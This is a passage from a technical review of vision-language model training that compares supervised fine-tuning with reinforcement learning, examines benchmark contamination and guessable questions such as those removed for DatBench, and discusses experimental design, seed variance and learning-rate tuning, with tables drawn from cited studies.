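*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using equal compute and the same starting model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in one of the tests, with the rule stated in the prompt. In the other task, the model followed a route using street images. It learned to give compass directions, but one test required "left" and "right" instead. Other tests used cards of a different colour and routes in new cities.

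| Unfamiliar test | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, new rule | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Cards, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The third row shows the accuracy of individual steps, and the other rows show the share of tasks completed. On every unfamiliar test, supervised fine-tuning made the model worse and reinforcement learning made it better.

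These are some of the largest effects of training method in any matched experiment, but the training data was extremely narrow. Training only on compass directions does little to teach a model to follow an instruction about which directions to use. Supervised examples covering both systems of directions might have prevented much of the collapse.

Reinforcement learning also worked better when the model received feedback from a checking program after each attempt and could try again. With the same compute, allowing ten attempts in a text-only version of the card game improved performance under a new rule by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points for one attempt.

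When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial supervised stage and trained the model with reinforcement learning alone in the text-only card game, every run failed because the model produced long, unstructured responses from which the program could not extract an answer. Reinforcement learning also failed to repair a model that had already had too much supervised training.

### Reinforcement learning as data selection

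Lu and colleagues offer an explanation based on training data for why reinforcement learning does better on unfamiliar tests. GRPO learns almost nothing from questions that the model always or never gets right, so it learns mostly from those of medium difficulty. They tested whether supervised fine-tuning would do as well with a similar selection. They had each model attempt every example eight times, then removed those it always got wrong and, in one version, also those it always got right.

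The table gives average accuracy on two sets of unusual pictures and two tests of locating objects from unfamiliar descriptions. All these models used adapters.

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all examples | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, all examples | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| Supervised, medium examples only | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| Supervised, easy and medium examples | 59.4 | 61.1 |

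(The paper gives the last figure as 62.1, but the four scores behind it average 61.1.)

Removing the hard examples was enough for supervised fine-tuning to overtake reinforcement learning, even though they made up only 13.5% of the photographs in the 7B model's training set. Hard examples caused larger changes to the parameters than other examples, which may be why a small number of them lowered performance so much. Selecting the examples and then fine-tuning was also three to five times faster than reinforcement learning.

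Example selection does not explain the whole gap between the methods. When all the parameters of the 3B model were updated, reinforcement learning scored 50.6% on ImageNet-R and supervised fine-tuning on medium examples scored 45.0%. At 7B the two were practically tied. Still, giving both methods the same dataset does not mean that they learn from the same examples.

Lu and colleagues also separated the source of the answers from the method, using 6,400 school questions. In one version, a large teacher model, GLM-4.5, wrote the worked answers for supervised fine-tuning. In another, the student learned from its own correct answers, much as it would in reinforcement learning. These are the averages over six reasoning tests:

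| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, teacher's answers | 48.5 | 53.9 |
| Supervised, model's own correct answers | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.1 | 53.1 |
| Supervised, teacher's answers to medium questions | 50.1 | 55.3 |

When the model's own answers were the source, the two methods scored within about half a point of each other. Using the teacher's answers instead raised scores by up to one point, and choosing questions of medium difficulty raised them by about another one and a half points.

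*No Labels, No Problem* (2025) reports a larger difference in a similar comparison. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model that uses a separate vision module, on high-scoring answers from their own reinforcement learning run. The model trained with reinforcement learning still scored 5.7 points higher on one spatial reasoning test and 5.0 higher on another, but only 1.4 higher on counting. It may have done better because reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely, whereas the supervised model learned only from good ones.

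### Weak students and strong teachers

The better method may also depend on the model. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained four Qwen models on questions from the same collection of datasets. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards questions for which the model's answers are all right or all wrong.

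| | Before | Supervised | GRPO | DAPO | Supervised, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 49.7 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 55.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning did better than GRPO on the three weaker models and worse on the strongest. Yu and colleagues attribute this to weak models seldom producing correct answers, which leaves them little success to learn from under GRPO. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found a similar pattern in text-only models, with supervised fine-tuning slightly ahead at 0.5 billion parameters and reinforcement learning ahead at 1.5 and 3 billion.

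The choice of teachers could also explain this pattern. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and its 32B relative wrote the worked answers for supervised fine-tuning, so the weaker students learned from much better models, while the strongest student was itself one of the two teachers. The advantage of supervised fine-tuning would therefore shrink as the students got stronger, even if weak models had no special difficulty with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning also used more data, with about 50,000 examples compared with 30,000 for reinforcement learning.

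Neither supervised fine-tuning nor GRPO consistently narrowed or widened the performance gap between larger and smaller models. Supervised fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the two Qwen2.5-VL models from 7.4 to 4.0 points but widened the gap between the two Qwen2-VL models from 8.8 to 14.7. GRPO narrowed the Qwen2.5-VL gap to 6.4 points and widened the Qwen2-VL gap to 14.3.

In these tests, supervised fine-tuning before GRPO helped the strongest model least, adding 1.0 point compared with 3.3 to 4.5 for the others. *Empowering Lightweight MLLMs with Reasoning via Long CoT SFT* (2025) found the reverse, with a gain of 0.6 points for a 3B model and 2.1 for a 7B model. In both studies, the models trained in two stages also received more training data.

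### Thinking and instruct versions of the same model

Some developers release a model in two versions, an "instruct" version that usually answers briefly and a "thinking" version that reasons at length before answering. DatologyAI compared such pairs on DatBench in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026). The thinking versions scored 36.8% higher in mathematics and 10.8% higher on charts, but 47.8% lower on documents and 53.5% lower on reading text in photographs. These are relative changes, so if an instruct model scored 50 on each skill, its thinking version would score about 68 in mathematics and 23 on text in photographs.

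DatologyAI attributes the losses to overthinking, with models getting stuck in unproductive loops over things they could not make out. The thinking models' wrong answers averaged about 1,200 tokens, 14 times the length of an instruct model's answers. But the company limited every answer to 4,096 tokens, and a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning gives no final answer, so some of the loss may come from the limit.

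Long reasoning looks less harmful on a wider set of tests. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for both versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on 30 benchmarks, with some scores taken from Alibaba's own reports. The thinking version averages 62.3, compared with 60.7 for the instruct version. The thinking version leads by 7.2 points in science and mathematics and by 6.1 on charts and text, including 86.0 to 83.1 on reading infographics, but trails by 5.2 on locating, counting and searching for objects. These benchmarks include little plain transcription, so the results don't directly contradict DatBench, but they show that long reasoning does not necessarily harm reading in general.

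The thinking and instruct versions share the same pretraining, so the difference between them must come from post-training and from the thinking version's extra computation when answering. The comparison mixes method with data, because a thinking model also trains on different examples, including long worked solutions. The difference disappeared when Sarch and colleagues gave both versions the same further reinforcement learning, after which the instruct version scored 66.1 and the thinking version 65.8.

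### How the effect varies between tasks

The same team compared data and method in one experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on FineVision and on their own Vero-600K, which contains 600,000 examples from 59 datasets. They then also used Vero-600K for reinforcement learning.

| | Before | FineVision, supervised | Vero-600K, supervised | Vero-600K, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts and text | 57.6 | 54.8 | 52.5 | 61.9 |
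| Science and mathematics | 41.0 | 37.4 | 40.1 | 46.7 |
| Space and action | 55.1 | 52.1 | 58.1 | 59.4 |
| Knowledge and recognition | 49.4 | 45.3 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| Locating, counting and searching | 50.1 | 40.1 | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Captions and following instructions | 64.8 | 52.2 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Average | 52.4 | 46.2 | 52.8 | 57.2 |

With supervised fine-tuning, switching the dataset to Vero-600K raised the average score by 6.6 points. Switching from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning on Vero-600K added another 4.4. The relative size of these two effects varies greatly by skill. For locating, counting and searching, the dataset made a difference of 12.6 points and the method only 2.3. On charts and text, Vero-600K was the worse dataset for supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning on it scored 9.4 points higher than supervised fine-tuning did.

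Part of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from reasoning. The supervised models learned to answer directly, while the reinforcement learning model learned to reason first. This difference probably explains why the method mattered so much for charts and science, where intermediate steps help. A supervised model trained on worked solutions might have closed some of the gap.

The choice of reward had a larger effect than the choice of algorithm. Three reinforcement learning algorithms scored between 54.3 and 54.7 in a shorter test. Replacing the team's varied scoring rules with a standard checker for mathematical answers lowered the overall average from 57.2 to 51.8 and the score for captions and following instructions from 70.6 to 34.3. The questions stayed the same, but the checker couldn't correctly score good answers to many of them.

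On ordinary benchmarks, switching from supervised to reinforcement learning on the same questions usually changes the average score by less than 5 points. In Lu and colleagues' reasoning tests, the difference was about half a point when both methods learned from the model's own answers. By comparison, DatologyAI's curation changed its average by 12 to 14 points. Method can matter far more when the test differs from the training examples. In the navigation task, the two methods finished more than 40 points apart under new directions and more than 60 points apart in new cities.

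## Benchmark scores and training data that resembles the test

Changing the training data can raise a VLM's average score by more than ten points, but a higher score doesn't always mean a more capable model, because the new data may just be more similar to the test. In *20/20 Vision Language Models*, data curation raised scores more than twice as much on benchmarks whose formats guided the curation as on other benchmarks.

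### Four ways that data can raise a score

New training data could raise a model's score on AI2D, a multiple-choice test of science diagrams, in four ways. The gain should disappear under different conditions depending on which of these caused it.

| What the new data adds | Example for AI2D | Where the gain should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Copied test items | The test diagrams with their questions and answers | On new questions from the same source |
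| Other items from the test's source | AI2D's own training set | On other tests of science diagrams |
| Practice in the answer format | Multiple-choice questions on any subject | On the same questions without the options |
| A more general ability | Many kinds of diagram, with questions about their labels and arrows | Nowhere, if the test requires reading a diagram |

The rules of benchmarking allow training on data that resembles the test, as long as it doesn't contain copies of the test items. Many benchmarks come with a training set, and developers use these sets openly. Wiedmann and colleagues merged three online versions of AI2D into one part of FineVision, and AI2D is also one of the 11 benchmarks on which they compared datasets. Training on such data can teach a real skill, but the gain may be narrower than the benchmark's name suggests.

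### Finding copied images

To look for copied test images, Wiedmann and colleagues used a network trained for copy detection, which turns each image into a vector. They measured how closely two vectors a and b point in the same direction with

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the directions are identical. They compared every training image with the images in 66 benchmark test sets and flagged it if its closest match reached 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees.

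A check for copied test images flagged 1.02% of the images in FineVision and between 2.15% and 3.05% of those in the three earlier datasets. The researchers removed the flagged images and retrained all the models. The average score fell by 1.6 percentage points for FineVision and by 2.7 to 3.7 for the others. FineVision's lead grew by one to two points, so copied images do not explain it.

FineVision's low percentage is partly a result of its size. About 1% of its 17.3 million images, or roughly 176,000, were flagged, which is more than in any of the smaller datasets. But the models trained on the smaller datasets saw each image more often, so they had more chances to memorise the copies.

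The method compares only images, so it flags a training example that pairs a test image with a new question, and it misses one that pairs a copied question with a different image. Removing the flagged images also removes some ordinary training in the tested skills, so the drops in score probably overstate the effect of memorised answers. Wiedmann and colleagues do not treat a match as proof of contamination, and they released FineVision with the flagged images still in it.

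Outsiders cannot run this check on a model whose training data is secret. They can only look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour, and those signs are unreliable. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained open VLMs on popular benchmarks and then applied existing detection methods, which either failed or gave inconsistent results.

### How DatologyAI built DatBench

A model can score well on some benchmarks by guessing, even if its training data contains no copied test items. DatologyAI tried to remove this advantage when it built DatBench in January 2026. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* describes how the company started with 33 existing datasets covering nine skills and used the answers of 27 models with 1 to 10 billion parameters to decide which questions to keep.

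It first turned multiple-choice questions into open ones where it could, so the model had to answer without seeing the options. A language model then judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one. On AI2D, average accuracy fell from 77.6% to 40.5%.

Lucky guesses explain only part of this fall. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among n options, its expected score is

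score = k + (1 − k)/n.

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it can't answer a question, a score of 77.6% means it can answer about 70% of the questions, so guessing accounts for 7 or 8 of the 37 points lost when the options are removed. Options also help a model that can recognise the right answer but not produce it, and some questions may be unclear without them.

Some questions, such as those beginning "Which of the following", make no sense without answer options. For these, DatologyAI presented the options in several orders and gave credit only if the model chose correctly every time. With four options, a random guess has a 25% chance of being correct on one attempt, and random guesses have a 0.4% chance of being correct on all four of four independent attempts.

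DatologyAI then ran all 27 models without the images. Some questions needed only general knowledge, such as how many stages a mosquito goes through. Others needed only arithmetic, or had a likely answer, such as "white" for the colour of a toilet. For most open-ended tests, DatologyAI discarded a question if even one model answered it correctly. For most multiple-choice tests, it set the threshold at five to eight models to allow for guessing.

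This filter removed 254,146 of 471,120 questions, or 54%. The share removed ranged from 16% for diagrams and tables to 72% for general questions about images.

The 72% doesn't mean that a typical model can answer 72% of the general questions without the image. About 97% of these questions come from VQA-v2, an older test with many yes-or-no questions, and a VQA-v2 question was discarded if any of the 27 models answered it correctly without the image. If each model had only a 5% chance of guessing correctly, at least one of 27 independent guesses would be right 75% of the time. A later method, in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026), discards a question only if at least two thirds of the models answer it correctly without the image.

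DatologyAI also looked for faulty questions among those that every model got wrong. It used GPT-5.2 to check each one against the image and the official answer, and removed any that were ambiguous, mislabelled or impossible to answer at the available resolution. The removed questions made up only 3% of the total but 42% of those on spatial reasoning.

The remaining questions form DatBench-Full. The smaller DatBench consists mainly of the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones, plus up to 20% that no tested model could answer.

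### Subtracting the text-only score

DatologyAI also subtracts a model's score without images from its score with them, and treats the difference as the contribution of vision. The difference was 60.2 points for counting and 42.3 for locating objects, but only 14.9 for spatial reasoning and 13.0 for mathematics.

A larger language backbone may guess answers better without the image because it has learned more and reasons better. DatologyAI argues that a stronger language model can therefore be mistaken for a stronger VLM. The invented scores below show how this could affect the gap between models of different sizes.

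| | With images | Without images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| Large model | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| Size gap | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Subtracting each model's score without images removes the 10-point gap, which suggests that the larger model's whole advantage comes from language. But the larger model had less room to improve, because it already answered 45% of the questions without the images. With them, it gained 25 of the remaining 55 points, or 45%, while the smaller model gained 25 of 65, or 38%. By this measure, the larger model also uses the images better. Neither calculation is exact, since a model that can guess an answer may also be able to get it from the image.

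### Size gaps on the original and cleaned tests

If blind guessing accounted for much of the gap between larger and smaller models, removing the guessable questions should narrow it. DatologyAI published its models' scores on the original tests, DatBench-Full and DatBench, so the gaps can be compared directly. The table shows the larger model's lead in percentage points, first averaged over the nine skills and then in mathematics alone.

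| | Original tests | DatBench-Full | DatBench | Mathematics, original | Mathematics, DatBench-Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2B to 4B | 9.5 | 9.7 | 11.4 | 15.3 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B to 8B | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| InternVL2, 2B to 8B | 11.6 | 11.9 | 15.8 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| InternVL3, 2B to 9B | 9.3 | 10.3 | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.8 |

Cleaning the tests hardly changed the average gap between larger and smaller models. In mathematics, where the images contribute least, the gap narrowed for all four pairs. Better guessing from text may therefore explain part of the larger models' lead in mathematics, but it doesn't explain most of their lead overall.

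One reason the average gap didn't shrink may be that cleaning also removed an advantage of the smaller models. A weaker model guesses on more questions, so multiple choice raises its score more. By the formula above, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 15 when each question has four options. Making these questions open-ended widens the measured gap again, which could offset the effect of removing questions that larger models guess better.

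The gaps are wider on DatBench than on DatBench-Full because DatologyAI chose questions for DatBench that strong models tend to answer correctly and weak models tend to miss. This selection makes DatBench efficient for ranking models, but it also accounts for part of any gap between model sizes measured there, so DatBench-Full is better for measuring how large a gap is.

Gaps that come from data can be checked in the same way. DatologyAI reports that curation raised its model's average by 11.7 points on the public benchmarks and by 11.3 on DatBench. Blind guessing and multiple-choice practice therefore explain little of the gain. But the two suites share several sources, including the RefCOCO tests, so the similar gains cannot rule out an advantage from training on examples that resemble those sources.

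### What the benchmarks have in common

In an earlier study, *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the skills behind benchmark scores without choosing the categories in advance. They fine-tuned four VLMs from 2023 on each of 23 tasks separately, then tested every resulting model and the four originals on 29 tasks, which produced 4 × 24 × 29 = 2,784 measurements.

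To compare tasks with different scoring scales, they calculated

transfer = (score after fine-tuning − original score) / (best score after any fine-tuning − original score).

If a model's score on a test starts at 40 and the most useful training task raises it to 60, a task that lowers it to 30 has a transfer of −0.5, because the 10-point drop is half the size of the 20-point gain. The most useful task was usually the test's own training set, so a model's score can depend heavily on whether its training data includes that set.

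Answer length had a surprisingly strong effect. For tests with answers of one to three words, training on other tasks with equally short answers barely changed scores (an average transfer of −0.03), while training on tasks with answers of more than 40 words gave −0.90. For tests that required long answers, training on short answers gave −0.85 and training on long ones −0.26. A dataset can therefore look poor because its answers differ in length from those the test requires. The effect is probably weaker in modern training mixtures, which include answers of many lengths.

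Tiong and colleagues then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. One factor dominated the captioning and question-answering tasks, and the researchers interpret it as a general visual and language ability. After removing its effect, they found six more factors. Two of these separated open questions from multiple-choice ones, even when both versions came from the same dataset. The others involved captioning, the contrast between reading text and reasoning, and spatial reasoning.

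An average over 20 benchmarks therefore provides far fewer than 20 independent results, and some of the differences between benchmarks come from format. The exact number of factors is less certain, because factors derived from the other three models fitted BLIP-2 poorly and none of the four had the broad instruction tuning that is now common.

### Giving every model the same practice

Practice with a benchmark's format could also explain why one model outscores another. The most direct test is to fine-tune both models on the same task data and compare them again. The gap should close if the weaker model lacked only practice. Any gap that remains must have another cause.

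Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this for 56 language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. "Training on the test task" is their term for using knowledge of the test during training, for instance by including similar questions. The practice doesn't require copied test items, and they regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

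They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding instruction data to pretraining. They then fitted

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · new + r,

where C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores rise above chance, and r is the score from random guessing. The variable "new" is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

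Next, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the difference between the groups became small and statistically insignificant.

This could have happened because fine-tuning hides real differences, so the researchers also tried to recreate the newer models' advantage artificially. They fine-tuned copies of older models on the task data and compared them with the unchanged originals. The copies had a lead similar to that of the newer models. This lead also disappeared when the researchers then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals on the same data.

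Changing the format of other tests gave similar evidence. ARC and HellaSwag test science knowledge and common sense. Researchers usually score them by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without listing the options in the prompt. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but they had a large one when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options as in MMLU. Memorised test items could not easily explain an advantage that depends on the format, so the newer models were probably just better at answering multiple-choice questions.

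The correction also changed comparisons between model families. Qwen 1.5 initially looked far better than Pythia, whose models scored no better than chance. After equal fine-tuning, the scores of both families followed nearly the same trend with compute. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking.

These results support the practice explanation for gaps between models with equal pretraining compute, but not for gaps between small and large models. Models with more pretraining compute still scored higher after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the older models on 64,000 MMLU-style examples raised the share of variation in scores explained by compute from 63% to 95%. However, compute depends on training tokens as well as parameters. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters but used a similar amount of pretraining compute.

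### Equal fine-tuning for vision-language models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that some "higher quality" datasets may do better mainly because they contain more data like the test. This may also be true of DataComp-VLM, where Farina and colleagues found that instruction-heavy mixtures scaled better than caption-heavy ones. Fine-tuning models from both groups on the same questions before testing would show how much of the advantage remains. Practice with the test's format is less likely to explain DataComp-VLM's lead over FineVision, because FineVision also consists of questions and answers.

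No known study applies equal fine-tuning to a large set of VLMs, but Wiedmann and colleagues did so with three models in an experiment on finding items on a screen. Two of the three were different sizes of SmolVLM2.

| ScreenSpot-V2 | Before | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2, about 0.5B | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| SmolVLM2, about 2B | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Size gap | 0.00 | 0.17 |

Neither model could do the task before fine-tuning, so the gap between the two sizes appeared in their scores only afterward. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder test, both models again started at zero, and after fine-tuning the larger one scored 0.07 and the smaller one 0.01. This evidence comes from one model family and one skill, but it fits the HoneyBee and MMFineReason experiments, in which fine-tuning different sizes on the same data left most of the gap in place.

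Equal fine-tuning also has drawbacks. It needs enough task data to give every model a similar level of practice, and for some skills that data is expensive or private. It can also make a well-trained model worse, as HoneyBee did to Qwen3-VL-8B. And if fine-tuning teaches a skill such as counting, it erases a real difference between a model that could already count and one that could not. The adjusted score measures performance after practice, so someone who plans to use the model as released needs the original score, preferably on questions that require the image.

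## How to design a comparison that separates data from method

Fine-tuning pretrained models on the same examples can reduce the differences between them, but it can't show whether data or method caused the gap that remains. To find out, a research group has to train its own models. Many groups start from a baseline and change one thing at a time, but this leaves combinations of changes untested.

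### Cross every dataset with every method

In a factorial design, researchers train one model for each combination of dataset and method. Two datasets and two methods require four models at each model size, and researchers need at least two sizes to study the effect of size. The scores below are invented and cover one size.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 50 | 52 |
| Dataset B | 54 | 62 |

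If B2 is the score with dataset B and method 2, and so on, then

data effect = [(B1 − A1) + (B2 − A2)] / 2 = (4 + 10) / 2 = 7

method effect = [(A2 − A1) + (B2 − B1)] / 2 = (2 + 8) / 2 = 5

interaction = (B2 − A2) − (B1 − A1) = 10 − 4 = 6.

The interaction means that switching to dataset B adds 6 points more with method 2 than with method 1. A group that changed one thing at a time from A1 would measure a gain of 4 points from data and 2 from method. It would expect the combination to score 56, but the combination scores 62. As *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out, two components that help only when combined look useless in one-at-a-time tests. Some sources, including Purdue University's statistics notes, divide the interaction by two, so readers should check which version a paper uses.

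*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five design changes on a small text-only language model, including a gate on the output of the attention layers. Adding only the gate to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019, but across 16 combinations of the five changes, the gate raised the loss by an average of 0.002, which is within the noise. A developer who tested only the gate would probably have kept it. The larger gains from the other changes mostly added up, so interactions between changes matter most for small improvements.

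A factorial design can still mislead if each factor combines several changes. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much accuracy small models lost when they trained on images and text instead of text alone, and compared this drop between a standard model and a looped one, which reuses some of its layers. But adding images also changed the language data, and the looped model also fed the text input back in. The design therefore can't isolate the interaction between adding images and reusing layers.

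### Testing a single new dataset

Developers often want to know whether one new dataset is worth adding to an existing mixture. Xie and colleagues designed an admission test for this as part of DecoupleMix. They start by splitting a small change in performance P into three parts:

dP = (∂P/∂r) · dr + Σ (∂P/∂x_c) · dx_c + (∂P/∂T) · dT.

Here r is the set of shares given to classes of data, such as captions or text recognition. Within each class c, x_c is how that share is divided among datasets, and T is the token budget. Adding a dataset to the pool and retraining can change all three, so the developer can't tell which one affected the score.

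The admission test holds the budget and the class shares fixed. The new dataset is added to one class, and the usual formula redivides that class's tokens, so only the allocation within that class changes. The result reflects both the benefit of the new data and the loss from using less of the class's other datasets. Calculating the weights first can save a training run, because a dataset that receives almost no weight doesn't need one.

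Xie and colleagues tried this approach with one text-recognition (OCR) dataset and compared it with two simpler ways of adding the data. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| | OCR | Largest change in another domain | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply adding the dataset | +1.5 | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| Displacing other OCR data | +0.5 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| Admission test | +0.3 | 0.6 | +0.2 |

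Simply adding the dataset gave the largest OCR gain, but it also increased OCR's share of training. A developer could have got some of that gain by using more of the OCR data already in the pool. The 0.3 points from the admission test are a better estimate of what the new dataset itself contributes.

The trial is weak evidence that the test works, because Xie and colleagues report no repeated runs and a gain of 0.3 could easily be chance. Displacing other OCR data also kept the class shares fixed, yet the general-domain score fell by 2.3 points. About half of that drop came from one benchmark, RealWorldQA, which fell from 71.2 to 65.5. Even in the admission test, another general benchmark, MME, fell by 2.3 points, but gains elsewhere in the domain offset the drop. Controlling the comparison removes misleading sources of improvement but often leaves a smaller effect that takes more runs to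 measure.

### How much scores vary between runs

Two training runs with the same data and method give different scores because the random seed changes the starting weights and usually the order of the examples. For the 2B models in *20/20 Vision Language Models*, the standard deviation across the three seeds, averaged over the 20 public benchmarks, was 2.66 points on the original data and 0.71 on the curated data.

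The standard error of a difference between two datasets, with n runs on each, is

SE = √(s_A²/n + s_B²/n),

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations between runs. For a typical benchmark this gives √(2.66² + 0.71²) ≈ 2.8 points with one run per dataset and 1.6 with three. As a rough rule, a difference should be at least twice its standard error before anyone treats it as real, which means 5.5 points with one seed and 3.2 with three. The rule is lenient here, because three runs give only a crude estimate of the standard deviation.

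The three RefCOCO tests inflate these figures because each varied by about 11 points between seeds on the original data. The table also shows the results without those tests and the results for the average over all 20 benchmarks, which is less noisy than most single scores.

| 2B model | SD, original data | SD, curated data | SE, one seed | SE, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical benchmark | 2.66 | 0.71 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
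| Typical benchmark, without RefCOCO | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Average of all 20 benchmarks | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The 11.7-point gain from curation is about 14 times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. Some of DatologyAI's smaller differences are much less certain. On the original data, increasing model size from 2B to 4B raised the average score by only 0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.1. Curation raised the 4B model's score by 1.0 point more than the 1B model's, but that difference has a standard error of 0.9. The 5.2-point gain in recognising brands has a standard error of 2.3, because scores on the original data varied so much.

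Many other studies trained each model only once. If their averages vary as much as those of DatologyAI's 2B model on the original data, a difference between two single runs needs to be about 4 points to stand out from run-to-run noise. DecoupleMix's leads of 1.4 to 2.0 points over stacking and DataComp-VLM's 1.1-point lead over FineVision at the smaller scale would be below that threshold, but DataComp-VLM's 5.4-point lead at the larger scale would be above it. If the averages vary as little as those of DatologyAI's curated 4B model, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold falls below 1 point and all these leads exceed it. The half-point gain from DecoupleMix's search over categories is doubtful in both cases. The noise depends heavily on the data and the model, so each group should measure its own.

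Running a finished model again with a new seed doesn't measure the variation from retraining. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reran Qwen3-VL-8B this way and found standard deviations below half a point, but warns against using them to judge whether two models differ. These standard deviations also leave out sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing on a particular set of questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the margin of error from a benchmark of 1,000 questions was 3.4 points, and the variation from retraining was roughly twice as large. Training with more seeds reduces only the variation from retraining. Adding questions reduces only the sampling error, and comparing two models question by question on the same test also removes some of it.

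Researchers should also check which parts of training the random seed changes. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the starting weights, but a quirk of the training software left the examples in the same order in every run, so the reported variation between runs is probably too low.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found a way to reduce noise in evaluations of text-only models without extra training. They trained 20 models, changing either the starting weights or the data order. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last few checkpoints, or saved copies, of a single run. Averaging the scores of the final checkpoints made rankings from small models slightly more reliable. Averaging can't replace separate seeds, though, because all the checkpoints from a run share its starting weights and data order.

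### Tuning, compute and borrowed abilities

Using the same learning rate for every dataset can favour one of them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small text-only model on a web dataset and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. The original dataset did better at one common learning rate, and the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

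DatologyAI used one learning rate for both datasets and all three model sizes. The models trained on the original data varied so much on RefCOCO that a different rate might have helped them, but the study didn't test this. The learning rate can also distort comparisons between methods, as the dispute over the encoder's rate showed. After preliminary tests, Sengupta chose a rate eight times as high for one optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) as for the other.

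A group should therefore tune the learning rate separately for each combination of dataset, method and size, with the same number of trials for each. Testing half, one and two times the usual rate is a reasonable minimum. If the best rate is at either end of the range, the group should extend the range. Wang and colleagues also offer a shortcut for ranking datasets, which is to train small models at a rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. Across 23 datasets, this brought the rankings much closer to those from larger, individually tuned models. They tested the shortcut only on text-only models that saw each example once, and it doesn't measure the size of the gap between datasets.

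The group also has to decide whether to match tokens or compute. Equal tokens usually mean nearly equal compute when two datasets are compared at one model size, but not when the models differ in size. On the same 25 billion tokens, DatologyAI's 4B model used about twice as much compute as its 2B model, so with the 2B model's compute it could have trained on only about 12 billion tokens. Matching tokens measures how much a larger model gains from the same training data, while matching compute shows which size makes better use of a fixed budget. A study of the size gap needs equal tokens, but it should also report compute.

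Teacher models use compute that the token count leaves out. Generating text takes about 2NT operations, where N is the teacher's parameter count and T is the number of tokens it writes. If a teacher with 72 billion parameters writes a billion tokens, it uses 1.44 × 10²⁰ operations, almost half as many as DatologyAI's 2B training run. Counting these operations doesn't remove the teacher's influence on what the student learns. To control for that influence, the group could have the same teacher rewrite the answers in both datasets, or add a third dataset with the curated selection but the original answers.

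Every model of a given size should start from the same pretrained backbone and encoder, unless researchers want to test those parts. If the backbones or encoders differ, researchers should also compare the models on lifetime compute.

### Choose the benchmarks before curating

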